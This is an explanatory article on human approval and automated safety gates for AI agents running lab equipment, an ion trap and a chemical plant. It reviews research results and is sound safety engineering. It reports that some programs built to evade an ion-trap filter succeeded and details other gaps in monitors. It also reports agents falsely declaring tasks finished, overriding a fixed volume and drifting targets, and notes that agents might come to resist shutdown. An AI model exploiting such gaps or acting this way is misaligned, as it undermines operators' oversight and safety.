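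Letting people overrule the monitor's blocks would probably weaken it, as the Claude Code trial suggested. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people only the cases the monitor can't decide, with a note of what is missing. In their test, people would have received eight requests, six of them for dangerous actions. If only 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, the same rates would produce roughly 330 harmless requests for each dangerous one, though that estimate is based on only two harmless cases.

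A person can often settle an "unknown" in a laboratory more easily than a question about intent. A technician can look into the tank, read a label or check whether a valve is open. These checks add evidence that the software lacks, which is a better use of the technician's time than giving a second opinion on the same information.

### Effects that leave no record

The monitor needs a complete record, which is easier to get from software than from physical equipment. A computer can log an agent copying a file, but liquid evaporates, residue stays in a pipe, and a colleague may top up a tank by hand without telling anyone. When the researchers hid part of the record, detection of cumulative violations fell to 64%. Because the gate also blocked unknowns, the agents completed only 76.7% of safe tasks, compared with 83% to 88% when the record was complete. A laboratory with few sensors would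 face the same trade-off between missing dangers and halting work, and it would probably be worse.

A record of commands can't fill the gap, because it doesn't show whether the commands took effect. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators had no indicator showing the position of a relief valve in the cooling system. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, lists this among the root causes and notes that a signal commanding the valve to close is not an adequate substitute. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, later required control rooms to have position indicators for such valves.

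Ancestry also works differently for chemicals than for files. A file built from raw invoices will always have them as its source, but acid is no longer acid once someone has neutralised it. A ledger that kept every ancestor permanently would keep blocking a harmless bottle, while one that dropped ancestors too early would miss residue. Someone who knows the chemistry has to decide which treatments remove a hazard, and a measurement such as pH should confirm that they worked.

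Builders of laboratory systems have begun to combine commands with measurements. The gate in *LabEvolver* (2026) checks each proposed action against the current state of the experiment and updates that state from physical feedback. For example, it blocks a robotic arm from picking up a pH meter while the arm is still holding a test tube. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes timestamped records that link every command to device states and measurements, but the proposal still needs systematic safety tests on real hardware. The ledger's results come entirely from office tasks, so its detection rates are weak evidence of how well a physical version would work.

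### When the software ignores the answer

A correct decision protects people only if the software follows it. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) checked whether software does so, in an audit in November 2026. They ran public workflows from n8n, a tool for connecting online services into automatic sequences, once with an approval and once with a rejection. Of the 59 workflows that allowed a fair comparison, 55 stopped after a rejection and four went ahead.

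Three of the four workflows went ahead whichever button the person pressed. One sent a customer a reply, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. The fourth had a separate path for rejections, but that path recorded the item as "Approved", an error that changing one word fixed. All four had a visible approval step, so an inspection that only confirmed its presence would have passed them. The researchers chose workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so 4 in 59 is not an estimate for n8n as a whole.

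Approved actions can also fail to run. In Google's agent toolkit, when a person approved two cancellations in one reply, only one went through. This happened in all three tasks tested, with each of three language models. CrewAI, another toolkit, dropped 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. The models themselves left only 7 of 300 approved tasks unfinished and carried out none of 300 rejected actions. A lost approval is mostly a nuisance in an office, but it could be dangerous in a laboratory if someone approves "start the cooling water" and "start the heater" together and only the heater starts.

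Another failure occurred because conditions changed between approval and action. In one test, a person approved a bank transfer on condition that a minimum balance remained. Another payment then reduced the balance, but the software still made the transfer in all four approved runs. The same failure could happen with the tank if someone approved an addition at 40 litres and another pump raised the level to 80 before the addition started.

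The machine must therefore execute exactly the action that the person approved, under the conditions they approved. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) adds that a compromised agent must not be able to produce the approval, and that the agent should not write the description the person reads. Otherwise a person might approve "top up tank 3" while the command empties it.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to enforce this. Each approval is a record of the exact item, the rules in force and the steps that led to the request. A separate program checks the record immediately before the action, and any change to the item after approval makes the approval invalid. Only that program holds the password or key needed to act, so the agent can't bypass it. The paper tests the design on records of past work, not in a live system. For the tank, an approval might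 read "add 40 litres to tank 3, once, within ten minutes, if the level is below 60". The pump would accept commands only from the program that checks those conditions.

The result needs checking as well. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares what an agent's action changed with what the person or application had approved. The next step proceeds only if the two match, not if they differ or the comparison is inconclusive. On 206 public office tasks, the software accepted every clean run and stopped every incorrect change that the researchers introduced. For databases, it can hold a change back and cancel it if something unexpected appears. A pump's action can't be held back this way, so the comparison has to happen after each addition. If the level has not risen by about 40 litres, the next addition waits until someone has found out why.

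## A trapped-ion laboratory: checking an agent's code before the hardware runs it

Nobody can undo what a pump has done, but software can sometimes predict what a program would make a machine do. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build a checkpoint for a physics laboratory at Duke University, which they describe in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*. An agent there writes its own control programs, and before a program can run, software simulates it and checks every step against limits that people have set.

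### The apparatus

An ion is an atom or molecule with an electric charge, so electric fields can hold it in place in a vacuum chamber. The Duke trap uses an electric field that alternates at radio frequency to hold a calcium ion and a charged molecule made of calcium, oxygen and hydrogen. Lasers slow the calcium ion, switch it between energy states and make it glow, which reveals its state. Lasers can't slow the molecule directly, but it shares the calcium ion's motion and slows down with it.

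The equipment needs frequent recalibration. Normally an expert takes a measurement, interprets it, changes a setting and measures again, often for hours. Wang and colleagues gave this work to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A wrong setting can damage the apparatus. Because the agent writes each program from scratch, the laboratory can't use Ren and colleagues' safeguard, a short list of commands that engineers have reviewed in advance.

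### From program to token

The agent can reach the hardware only through an automated gate called the safety filter. When the agent submits a program, the filter first scans the text for known kinds of misuse, such as commands that would take over the computer. It then runs the program on a separate machine, where software models stand in for the real devices. This simulation lists every hardware operation the program would perform, including each voltage, each pulse, and the frequency and strength of each signal.

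The filter compares the list with the bounds an operator set for each device. If everything is within bounds, the filter issues an authorization token, a digital permit that covers one exact request and works once. If the agent changes the program, it needs a new token. For some requests, only a person can issue the token, and the agent cannot access some equipment at all.

| What the agent requests | What happens | The operator's part |
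|---|---|---|
| A program with every operation within bounds | The filter issues a token | Set the bounds earlier |
| A program with any value out of bounds | The filter blocks it | None, unless the bound is wrong |
| A program that the simulator can't evaluate | The filter blocks it and refers it to a person | Review it by hand |
| Switching off the trap's radio-frequency field | The request waits | Issue a token or refuse |
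| Opening the valve that lets oxygen into the chamber | The filter blocks it | Keep control of the valve |
| Heating the oven that supplies calcium | Impossible, since the agent has no connection to the oven | Run the oven |

Switching off the radio-frequency field releases every ion in the trap. The laboratory then has to load new calcium and let one ion react with oxygen to form the molecule again. A limit on maximum power would not prevent this, because zero is below any maximum. The operator could also set a minimum, but that would block the laboratory from emptying the trap when it needs to. Whether to empty the trap at a given moment depends on what people still want to do with the ions, and a list of hardware operations doesn't include that information.

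Losing the ions hurts no one, so human approval here protects the work rather than people's safety. A gate that refers irreversible actions to a person also suits the trap better than it suits a dispensing robot, because the agent can repeat a laser pulse thousands of times with the same two ions. Requests to empty the trap should be rare enough for an operator to think about each one.

### Why the filter checks effects

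Suppose an operator limits a signal's strength to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A program could set it to 0.8 directly, start at 0.1 and add 0.1 seven times in a loop, or give the equivalent value in the device's internal units. Someone scanning the code for large numbers would probably notice only the first version, but the simulator lists all three as 0.8.

Wang and colleagues tested the filter on the control hardware of a second trap, at the University of Maryland, with no ions in use. They submitted 1,932 programs, many of them designed to evade it. The filter rejected every ordinary command that exceeded a limit, including those that reached the forbidden value through a loop. It also approved all 631 realistic calibration programs.

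With no false stops in 631 programs, the true false-stop rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, with 95% confidence (the upper limit is about 3/*n* when *n* trials produce no errors). The result also depends on bounds wide enough for ordinary calibration, and tighter ones would have blocked some of the same programs. But the filter doesn't use a language model to make its decisions, so it always treats a given program the same way under the same bounds. If it does block a harmless program, the operator can fix the problem by correcting the bound once.

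Some programs designed to deceive the filter got through. The text scan is a weak point because programmers can write the same forbidden operation in many ways. The simulator also doesn't reproduce every feature of every device. Wang and colleagues designed the system for an agent that makes honest mistakes, and they plan to strengthen it by replacing the scan's list of forbidden constructs with a list of permitted ones. The new list would reject more unfamiliar but legitimate code, though probably not much, since the calibration programs used only simple, direct commands.

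### What the agent did, and where it needed help

The agent built a set of calibration routines in five stages, each from a short prompt and some facts about the equipment. Only the stage that cooled the ions' motion needed further advice. Operators told the agent to take more measurements and test the results more strictly. They also asked for a faster procedure, and the agent shortened it from about 80 milliseconds to 19. By the end, the ions had almost as little motion as quantum mechanics allows.

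A harder task was to cancel the magnetic field from the building's power lines, which disturbs the calcium ion's state 60 times a second. The agent measured the disturbance and used a coil to produce an opposing field. The ion's signal then lasted about 1.5 milliseconds, whereas without the correction it first collapsed after about 0.18 milliseconds. The instrument driving the coil was outside the simulation, so the agent could use it only with tokens from an operator. A token can allow a set number of uses, which saves prompts in a task like this, but a multi-use token would be a poor choice for emptying the trap.

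Operators had to step in repeatedly during this task. The agent kept adjusting the same two settings after they had stopped making a difference, and declared several times that it had finished. The researchers later asked the model most of the same physics questions separately, and it answered them correctly. They suspect that the long record of its earlier attempts kept it repeating the wrong approach, though they base this on a single campaign. People also had to readjust lasers and reload ions by hand.

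The operators' advice was about physics, not safety. If they had had to approve every pulse, they would have had little attention left to notice that the agent was stuck, so the automated gate may have improved the science as well as safety.

### Where the bounds fall short

The filter can enforce only the limits someone has written. For example, several channels can feed one laser beam. If each channel has a limit but their total does not, the agent can make the beam too strong without breaking a rule, much as three permitted additions overfilled the tank in the previous section. The paper is also inconsistent about devices with no limits set. According to its description of the design, the filter blocks them and calls an operator, but according to its list of limitations, the filter lets them through. A laboratory that copies the design should test this before connecting anything valuable.

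After an operator tightens a bound, the filter may still approve programs that violate it. To save time, the filter remembers programs that have passed and approves identical copies without a new simulation. Suppose a program with a signal strength of 0.45 passed yesterday under a limit of 0.5, and the operator lowers the limit to 0.4 today. The program can still run until the operator cancels its stored approval by hand. Wang and colleagues considered it impractical to simulate every stored program again after each change. The filter could instead record which version of the bounds each program passed and, after a change, repeat the simulation only when the agent next submits that program.

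Programs that react to measurements are harder to check. The simulator assumes that the light detector always counts zero, as if the ion never glowed. If a program doubles the laser power whenever the ion glows, the doubled power never appears in the list. Simulating every possibility soon becomes impractical, because *n* yes-or-no measurements can produce

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ⁿ

different paths through the program. Ten measurements give 1,024 paths, and 30 give more than a billion. A loop that repeats until a measurement succeeds has no fixed number of paths at all. The filter rejects such programs when it recognises them. This cost nothing in the calibrations, which fix every operation before the first measurement, but it rules out experiments that must respond within nanoseconds. A limit built into the device avoids the problem, as industrial shutdown systems do, because it applies whichever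 path the program takes.

Even if the list is correct, a program may stay within every bound and measure nothing useful. In the ion trap this mostly wastes time, and the agent may notice the problem when it sees the data. The same kind of error could do more harm in a chemistry laboratory, where a robot can dispense the permitted volume of the wrong liquid.

### Simulating liquids and setting operating limits

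Simulation can catch some mistakes with liquids too. The system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* models the robot's workspace, including how much liquid is in each container, and tries every block of commands on a copy of that model before the robot moves. Because the copy starts from the current state, it can reveal that a container is already empty or that a plate still has its lid on. In one test, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the simulator rejected the move and the agent used seven tips instead.

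The simulator did not predict that dye would cling to the insides of the tips, which added about 40% to some transfers. The agent found the cause afterwards by running a separate experiment. All the tests used food colouring and water, so they did not show how well the system's rules on chemical compatibility would prevent a dangerous reaction.

*Safe-SDL* proposes a more general way to set operating limits. The laboratory describes its state *x*, meaning all its temperatures, pressures, positions and materials, and writes each limit as a condition:

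*c*₁(*x*) ≤ 0, *c*₂(*x*) ≤ 0, and so on, all at the same time.

A limit of 80 °C becomes *T* − 80 ≤ 0. Other conditions can keep two chemicals apart or a robot arm out of a certain area. But a reactor at 79 °C that is heating quickly satisfies the temperature condition and may still be about to break it. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a rule that slows the machine as it approaches a limit. For temperature, the rule can take the form

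rate of heating ≤ γ × (80 − *T*),

where γ sets how cautious the controller is. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the reactor may heat by 2 °C a minute at 60 °C, but by only 0.5 °C a minute at 75 °C. When the agent asks for more, the controller substitutes the closest command that satisfies the rule.

This suits machines too fast for a person to supervise. But the substitution changes the experiment, so the record has to show it or the agent may misread the results. The rule also fails if a reaction gives off heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, because no available command will then keep the reactor below 80 °C. Someone has to rule out that reaction before it starts.

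*Safe-SDL* also describes six levels of autonomy, from full human control to no human control. A laboratory would typically move from continuous human monitoring to independent work within fixed limits after hundreds of operations without an incident, and would drop back after a single incident. Hundreds may not be enough, because by the 3/*n* rule, 300 operations without an incident are still compatible with an incident rate of 1 in 100, which is far too high if an incident means a toxic release. The framework suggests human review of new or high-risk experiments but leaves it optional.

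### Can a model recognise a dangerous task?

A high-risk experiment can reach a reviewer only if someone or something has recognised the risk. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models that interpret images can recognise such risks. They photographed 164 laboratory tasks through a robot's cameras, at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, and sorted them into four levels of risk. A robot may do harmless tasks by itself and must double-check low-risk ones. At moderate risk it should stop and alert a person, and at high risk it should refuse.

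The best of the 33 models, GPT-5.2, scored 53.7 out of 100 for safety, compared with 87.3 for people with relevant training. The score averages several measures, some of which reward close agreement with experts' lists of hazards, so 53.7 doesn't mean that almost half the plans were dangerous. On a simpler measure, people recognised the two higher levels of risk 94.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 77.1% and GPT-5.2 67.1%. Nearly all of these two models' errors were underestimates. Models tended to overlook glassware and other transparent objects, which are common in laboratories.

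The newest models in this test date from late 2025, and current ones may do considerably better. Still, the models mistook dangerous tasks for routine ones, which is the worst kind of error for a checkpoint. If the model decides which tasks to refer, the reviewer never sees the ones it misjudges this way.

Another approach lets a model look for hazards but leaves the decision to fixed rules. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* with SafeGate, which checks spoken or written commands to household robots. A language model considers the task, the surroundings and the person being served, and lists possible hazards and missing facts. The software then matches each hazard to a human-written template for preventing it. Under the fixed rules, SafeGate rejects a command if a serious hazard can't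 be prevented, asks the user for any important missing facts, and otherwise lets the robot proceed under the conditions in the templates. If a hazard has no template, a person has to write one first.

In a test with 230 commands, SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe ones and 77 of the 83 safe ones. GPT-4o alone also accepted no unsafe commands, but it accepted only 43 of the safe ones. Two earlier systems, which relied on rules about what a plan may contain, accepted 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands.

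SafeGate was less good at requesting clarification, which it did for 28.3% of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o alone. It made no errors on 100 unsafe commands, but with a sample that small, its true miss rate could still be about 3%. If only 1 command in 1,000 were unsafe, blocking 6 in 83 safe commands would produce about 72 false stops for each true one. The trapped-ion filter had no false stops in a much larger sample, but its task was easier because comparing a voltage with a limit doesn't require interpreting what someone meant. Household commands also differ from laboratory work, and Obi and colleagues report only general impressions from their trials with a real robot.

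### Thousands of recipes without individual review

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks relied on automatic checks in a much larger project. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a fluorescent protein without living cells. Ginkgo's robots in Boston prepared and tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds and six months, it designed 480 plates containing 29,527 different mixtures. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record.

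Smith and colleagues describe no human review of individual designs. Software checked each plate's layout, control samples, number of repeats, available reagents and permitted volumes. Enough designs failed that the team generated twice as many as it needed. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes the check as ensuring that the robots could physically carry out the experiments, a narrower aim than safety. In some rounds, a language model also graded the designs that passed, but its grades had no clear connection with the results.

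Two of the 480 plates had fundamental flaws, which the team discovered only after running them. In one, GPT-5 overrode a fixed volume, which made the mixtures larger than intended. The team then added a rule to prevent this. In the other, a unit-conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, so no protein formed. The software could have caught this error too, but only if someone had thought to require the other ingredients. The number of flawed plates may be higher, since a subtler mistake could look like an ordinary poor result.

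Reading all the mixtures at ten seconds each would have taken about 82 hours, and a tired reader would probably have missed mistakes anyway. Skipping this review was reasonable because a mistake wasted little more than one plate. If the ingredients were explosive or toxic, one flawed plate in 240 would be far too high an error rate.

People did make several decisions that affected every plate. Ginkgo's staff wrote the programs that moved the robots, and GPT-5 could choose only what went into each well. Staff also prepared and loaded the reagents. When GPT-5 suggested new reagents, staff asked it to rank them, then bought those that were commercially available and added them to the permitted list. OpenAI reports that reagent handling and improvements to the procedure still required human oversight.

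### Which decisions should reach a person

Changes to the bounds most need a person's attention, because every later automatic approval depends on them. An agent that can raise its own limits can in effect approve its own programs. Liu and colleagues prevent this by not letting their agent approve its own campaigns. Changes to the bounds should also be rare enough to review carefully. Before a new bound takes effect, the software could rerun recent programs and show the operator which would now pass or fail. A person deciding whether to raise a limit from 0.5 to 0.8 would learn much more from that list than from the two numbers.

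Irreversible steps need a person's approval when the loss would be large and its importance depends on information the software doesn't have. Emptying the ion trap and using the last of a rare sample both need approval, but dispensing one of 500 identical drops does not. The person has to approve the step before it starts. In Liu and colleagues' laboratory, the stop button ends the agent's current turn but does not interrupt an injection that the instrument has already begun.

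The case for human approval of hazardous reagents rests more on reasoning than on experiments. The Duke laboratory doesn't let the agent control its oxygen valve. A chemistry laboratory can't withhold every dangerous substance, but it can require a person to approve each one before it joins the permitted list, with a maximum quantity and the mixtures it may go into. Software can then enforce those limits each time the robot dispenses the substance, and refer any new mixture back to the person. The LABSHIELD results are a reason not to let the agent decide which substances are hazardous. The technician who loads the bottles provides a further check, since the robot can't dispense what nobody has put within its reach. The approval still has to cover combinations, because a laboratory may have good reasons to load both acid and bleach.

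## A chemical plant: operators, automatic shutdown and AI agents

A wrong setting in a chemical plant can start a fire or release toxic gas, whereas in the trapped-ion laboratory it usually wastes time or loses a few ions. Engineers therefore put several layers of protection between a fault and an accident in the plant, and an operator's quick response is only one of them. An agent that adjusts the plant must not weaken any of these layers.

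### Four layers

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated plant that turns isopropanol, a common solvent, into acetone and hydrogen in a heated reactor, then separates the acetone in a distillation column. The reactor's pressure illustrates how work is divided among the layers.

| Layer | What it does about reactor pressure | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | Keeps pressure near 3.0 bar by adjusting a hydrogen vent | Choose the target |
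| Alarm and operator | Warns of abnormal pressure before it reaches the shutdown limits | Find the cause and act in time |
| Safety instrumented system | At 4.00 bar, stops the heating and opens the vents; at 4.35 bar, also restricts the feed and stops the plant | Set the limits and test the equipment beforehand |
| Physical relief | A valve opens under the pressure itself | Choose and maintain the valve |

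A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Each of its functions is called an interlock. The simulated plant has 11 interlocks, eight ordinary control loops and 22 alarms.

The layers need to be independent, or one fault can defeat several of them. In one test, the pressure sensor used for ordinary control reads 1.2 bar too low. The controller vents less hydrogen to bring the reading back up, so the true pressure rises, and an alarm that uses the same sensor may stay silent. The interlocks measure pressure separately and still act at 4.00 bar. If they shared the faulty sensor, they would not act until the true pressure reached 5.20 bar.

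Separate sensors are not enough if the layers share a valve. In another test, the hydrogen vent can open only to 20%, so an interlock's command to open it fully has little effect. The plant therefore has a second vent and a relief valve.

### How the layers multiply

Suppose that a dangerous fault happens once in ten years, the operator misses 1 alarm in 10, and the shutdown system fails 1 time in 100. If these failures are independent, then

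accidents per year = 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,

or one accident in 10,000 years. A relief valve would reduce the risk further, but many accidents, such as an overflowing tank, involve no high pressure for it to relieve.

Now suppose an agent's mistake causes the fault and also disables the alarm. For example, the agent might write a wrong value into a settings file that the controller and the alarm both read. Without the alarm, the operator's factor rises from 1/10 to 1, and the plant can expect an accident once in 1,000 years. If the mistake also disabled the shutdown system, the plant could expect one every ten years.

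Even an occasional connection between layers matters. If a share *s* of the faults disables the alarm, then

accidents per year = 1/10 × [*s* + (1 − *s*)/10] × 1/100.

With *s* at 10%, the risk nearly doubles, to one accident in about 5,300 years. For the shutdown system, the risk doubles if only 1% of the faults disable it, because its chance of failing rises from 1% to about 2%. The more reliable a layer is, the smaller the share of faults needed to double its chance of failing, so an agent's access to the shutdown system should be the most restricted. In the simulated plant, the agents cannot change the shutdown limits or bypass the interlocks.

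The figure of 1 in 100 also depends on people. A shutdown switch may sit unused for years, so a fault in it can stay hidden until someone tests it. As an approximation,

chance of failure when needed = time between tests ÷ (2 × average time until a hidden fault).

If a switch develops a hidden fault every 50 years on average and someone tests it every year, it fails about 1 time in 100 when needed. Testing it only every five years raises that to about 1 in 20, and the plant's expected accident rate rises from once in 10,000 years to once in 2,000. At Buncefield, the independent switch was out of action on the night the tank gauge stuck. People can take as long as they need to test such a switch or to decide whether maintenance staff may bypass it for an afternoon.

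### When an operator's response counts

The 1 in 10 figure for the operator is a planning convention, not a measurement from a particular control room. Engineers use it when the alarm is clear, the operator has practised the action it calls for, and there is enough time to act. If there is too little time, a careful analyst gives the operator no credit and sets the factor back to 1.

In the simulated plant, the time available to an operator depends on the fault. If nobody intervenes, the interlocks stop the plant seven minutes after the failure of the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column, 39 minutes after the failure of the pump at the bottom, and 71 minutes after the failure of the feed pump. When the pressure sensor reads low, they stop the plant after more than three hours. An operator who needs ten minutes to diagnose a fault and start a spare pump is too late in the first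 case but has plenty of time in the others.

The convention also assumes that the operator isn't busy with other alarms. By a common rule of thumb, one operator can handle about one alarm every ten minutes on average, and more than ten in ten minutes is a flood. A single fault can cause several alarms. For example, a failed pump soon disturbs levels and temperatures elsewhere. To reduce the number of alarms, engineers make an alarm that starts at a limit *L* clear only when the reading falls below *L* − *h*, where *h* is a small margin. A reading that hovers around the limit then produces one alarm instead of dozens.

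An agent could help by telling the operator which fault caused a group of alarms. Vyas and Mercangöz tested this in 20 scenarios, at the moment the software first confirmed a fault in each. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, ranked a true fault first in 15 scenarios, the larger GPT-5 mini in 18, and a simple program with fixed rules in 14. All three had a true fault among their top three guesses every time. An operator who accepted GPT-5 nano's first guess would have started with the wrong fault in five scenarios, so a display should show all three guesses. The framework's diagnosis agent also lists evidence for and against each fault, along with checks an operator could make to tell the faults apart.

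However, an operator who relies on the agent's diagnosis is no longer independent of the agent. If the agent causes a fault and then misdiagnoses it, the operator may do the wrong thing even if the alarm works. The 1 in 10 figure for the operator is easier to defend if the alarm and the main readings reach the operator without passing through the agent.

### An agent on a distillation column

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, choose new purity targets every five minutes for the top and bottom products of a simulated column. An ordinary controller adjusted the flows to reach those targets.

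Rosenthal compared the agent with a standard industrial controller that plans its adjustments from a mathematical model of the column. The agent's errors were about ten times as large as the controller's when it had to keep the column steady as the feed changed. Its errors were about a third as large when it had to bring the column to its target from unfamiliar conditions, but roughly half of its runs on that task failed. Rosenthal recommends the standard controller for routine operation and an agent only where the plant needs a new plan. This division also suits human approval, because new plans are rarer than routine adjustments and usually leave more time for review.

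In some runs, an automated gate tested the agent's proposed targets. It copied the state of the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with those targets, and checked the result against nine limits. If the copy broke any of them, the gate kept the last targets that had passed. Like the trapped-ion filter, the gate used no language model.

The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, or 32%. It blocked 534 of these because a safety limit left no room for normal operation: the plant was supposed to make a product of 99% purity, and the upper limit was also 99%. Ordinary control overshot by at most a few hundredths of a percentage point, and the gate counted that as a violation. In one set of operating conditions, it blocked the first proposal in all 50 runs, and the runs ended there because the gate had no previously approved target to use instead.

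In 221 of the 590 blocks, the agent's target was already correct and the gate replaced it with the same value. In another 318, the gate replaced a wrong target with the correct one, as it should. But the badly placed limit caused at least 262 of those 318 blocks, so the gate's success was partly luck.

If the gate had sent each blocked proposal to an operator, one column would have produced an alert about every 16 minutes, more than half the rate the rule of thumb allows for a whole control room position. In three of the five tests under normal conditions, the gate blocked 11 of the 12 proposals each hour. An operator would soon learn to dismiss these alerts, including the few that mattered. A person would be more useful before the plant starts, when they could notice that the target and the limit are the same number and leave a small gap between them.

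The gate also had trouble with gradual change. After the feed increased, the agent sometimes lowered its target to match the falling purity instead of trying to restore it. Each small step was safe for the next 30 minutes, so the gate let it through. By the time the gate blocked a proposal, the last accepted target was already wrong. In the conditions where this happened most, the gate cut the typical error from 6.4 to 0.5 on Rosenthal's scale, but none of the runs that Rosenthal examined got back to the required purity within the hour.

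This is another case of decomposition, in which the agent moves the target a little at a time. A cumulative limit would help, such as requiring a person's approval before the agent moves the target more than a set distance from the one the person originally chose. The agent's instructions mattered even more. They had not made clear whether the agent should hold the original target or follow the plant. Adding one sentence to them reduced the runs with this behaviour from 6 in 10 to none in 10. The statements of scope in the Claude Code retest worked in a similar way.

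### Five ways to judge an intervention

Rosenthal's agent chose targets for a working column, while the agents in OperAItor take over part of an operator's job when something breaks. They can start a spare pump, change a target, reduce the feed or request emergency cooling. Vyas and Mercangöz gave them 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them.

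The experiment compared five ways of deciding whether to carry out an agent's proposal. The table shows results for GPT-5 nano, which could make a new decision every five minutes, and Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model that acted mainly when a new alarm appeared.

| Check on the proposal | Stops with GPT-5 nano | Average time per decision, GPT-5 nano | Stops with Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the command is valid | 9 of 20 | 21 s | 13 of 20 |
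| The same model acts as judge | 11 | 29 s | 15 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 5 | 167 s | 12 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 42 s | 7 |
| Fixed rules plus simulation | 6 | 143 s | 9 |

The judge made things worse for both models. It approved some harmful actions and rejected some useful ones, perhaps because it had the same weaknesses as the agent. When GPT-5 nano also acted mainly on new alarms, the differences were smaller, and every method had 5 to 7 stops. Two other models had 7 stops with nearly every method. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little. The fixed rules helped the weakest model most, but they came with a different planning step and more detailed feedback, so the rules alone may not explain the improvement.

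An unchecked agent can be worse than no agent. In one scenario, a drum that stores liquid from the top of the column began to leak. The unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster, and the plant stopped after 13 minutes, compared with 36 minutes without an agent. With the simulation check, the agent reduced the feed and changed a temperature target, and the drum held enough liquid until the leak ended.

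The simulation check used an exact copy of the plant, and the plant's clock stopped while the software was deciding, neither of which would be possible at a real plant. When the pump at the top of the column fails, the plant has seven minutes before it stops. In a separate test, the software took two minutes to confirm this fault. An average simulation check with GPT-5 nano would take almost three more, leaving about two minutes for a person to read the proposal and for the action to work. With Qwen3 8B, also tested, the average decision took more than five and a half minutes, so the plant would have stopped before anyone saw the proposal.

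A plant stop is expensive, but it usually means that the shutdown system has worked. In four scenarios where the column lost most of its cooling, none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could keep the plant within its limits, so the best decision was to call a person or let the plant stop. If engineers reward an agent only for keeping the plant running, it may learn to resist a necessary shutdown. But fewer stops also mean that the plant relies on its shutdown system less often, which by the arithmetic above lowers the risk of an accident, as long as the agent doesn't add faults of its own.

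In an earlier design, described in *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), agents propose a recovery, and software simulates it and checks the result against fixed rules. If no proposal passes within the time limit, the safety system takes over. The team tested two small OpenAI models on a simulated mixing rig with four tanks. GPT-4.1-mini recovered the rig in all 60 runs, taking 33 seconds on average, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 51, taking 41 seconds.

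The weaker model never left out a device it needed, but it sometimes switched on extra ones. When a pump was worn, 71 of the model's 184 activations were wrong because it kept starting the pump that the plan was meant to avoid. A rule that allows only the devices named in the plan would block these activations.

Requests to people need a time limit too. An operator may be dealing with another alarm when an agent asks for approval to reduce the feed, so the software needs a default action for when the time runs out. If the plant is drifting towards a limit, the default should be an action that engineers have already judged safe, such as an orderly shutdown. The software should not treat a busy operator's silence as approval of the agent's proposal.

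### Approving a new control program

Agents also write the programs that run machines. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, built an assistant for programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that operate valves, motors and conveyor belts. It has four levels of access:

1. It gives advice in a chat.
2. It writes code when the engineer asks for it.
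3. It compiles the code when the engineer starts that step, which shows whether the controller can run it.
4. It loads the program onto the controller after the engineer confirms.

The fourth level is the important checkpoint and justifies a long review, because a single confirmation there covers everything the machine does until someone changes the program. But in the published example, the engineer loads the program straight after it compiles successfully. Compilation can't show that a piston will push at the right moment. The demonstration machine only sorts metal discs, so a mistake would do little harm. A more dangerous machine would need a simulation or a slow test run between the third and fourth levels.

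The engineers also had to explain the machine's layout to the model, because the signal lists did not show where the discs entered or which way the belt moved. A reviewer who knows the machine can check these details in a few minutes. Kersting and Benndorf have not yet measured how often the assistant's programs are correct, or how often engineers catch the incorrect ones.

Research on buildings has been similarly cautious. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* reviewed research up to March 2026. Only four of its 66 studies let a language model act alone. None did so in a high-risk role, such as running emergency ventilation, so the review can't show how an agent would perform in one. It rated none of the systems as ready for industry to adopt, three as suitable for trials soon and 63 as fit only for research.

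### What nine security agencies advise

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published voluntary advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) advises operators of critical infrastructure to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. It also warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

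The agencies suggest three kinds of trigger for involving a person: a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor, and a change of state. In the simulated reactor, a threshold could let the agent choose pressure targets between 2.5 and 3.4 bar and send anything else to an operator. If two pressure sensors disagreed, the agent would have to stop making changes until someone found out why. Starting the plant, shutting it down or switching to a new feed would be changes of state and would need approval first. Changes of state are the most promising trigger because they are usually planned and infrequent.

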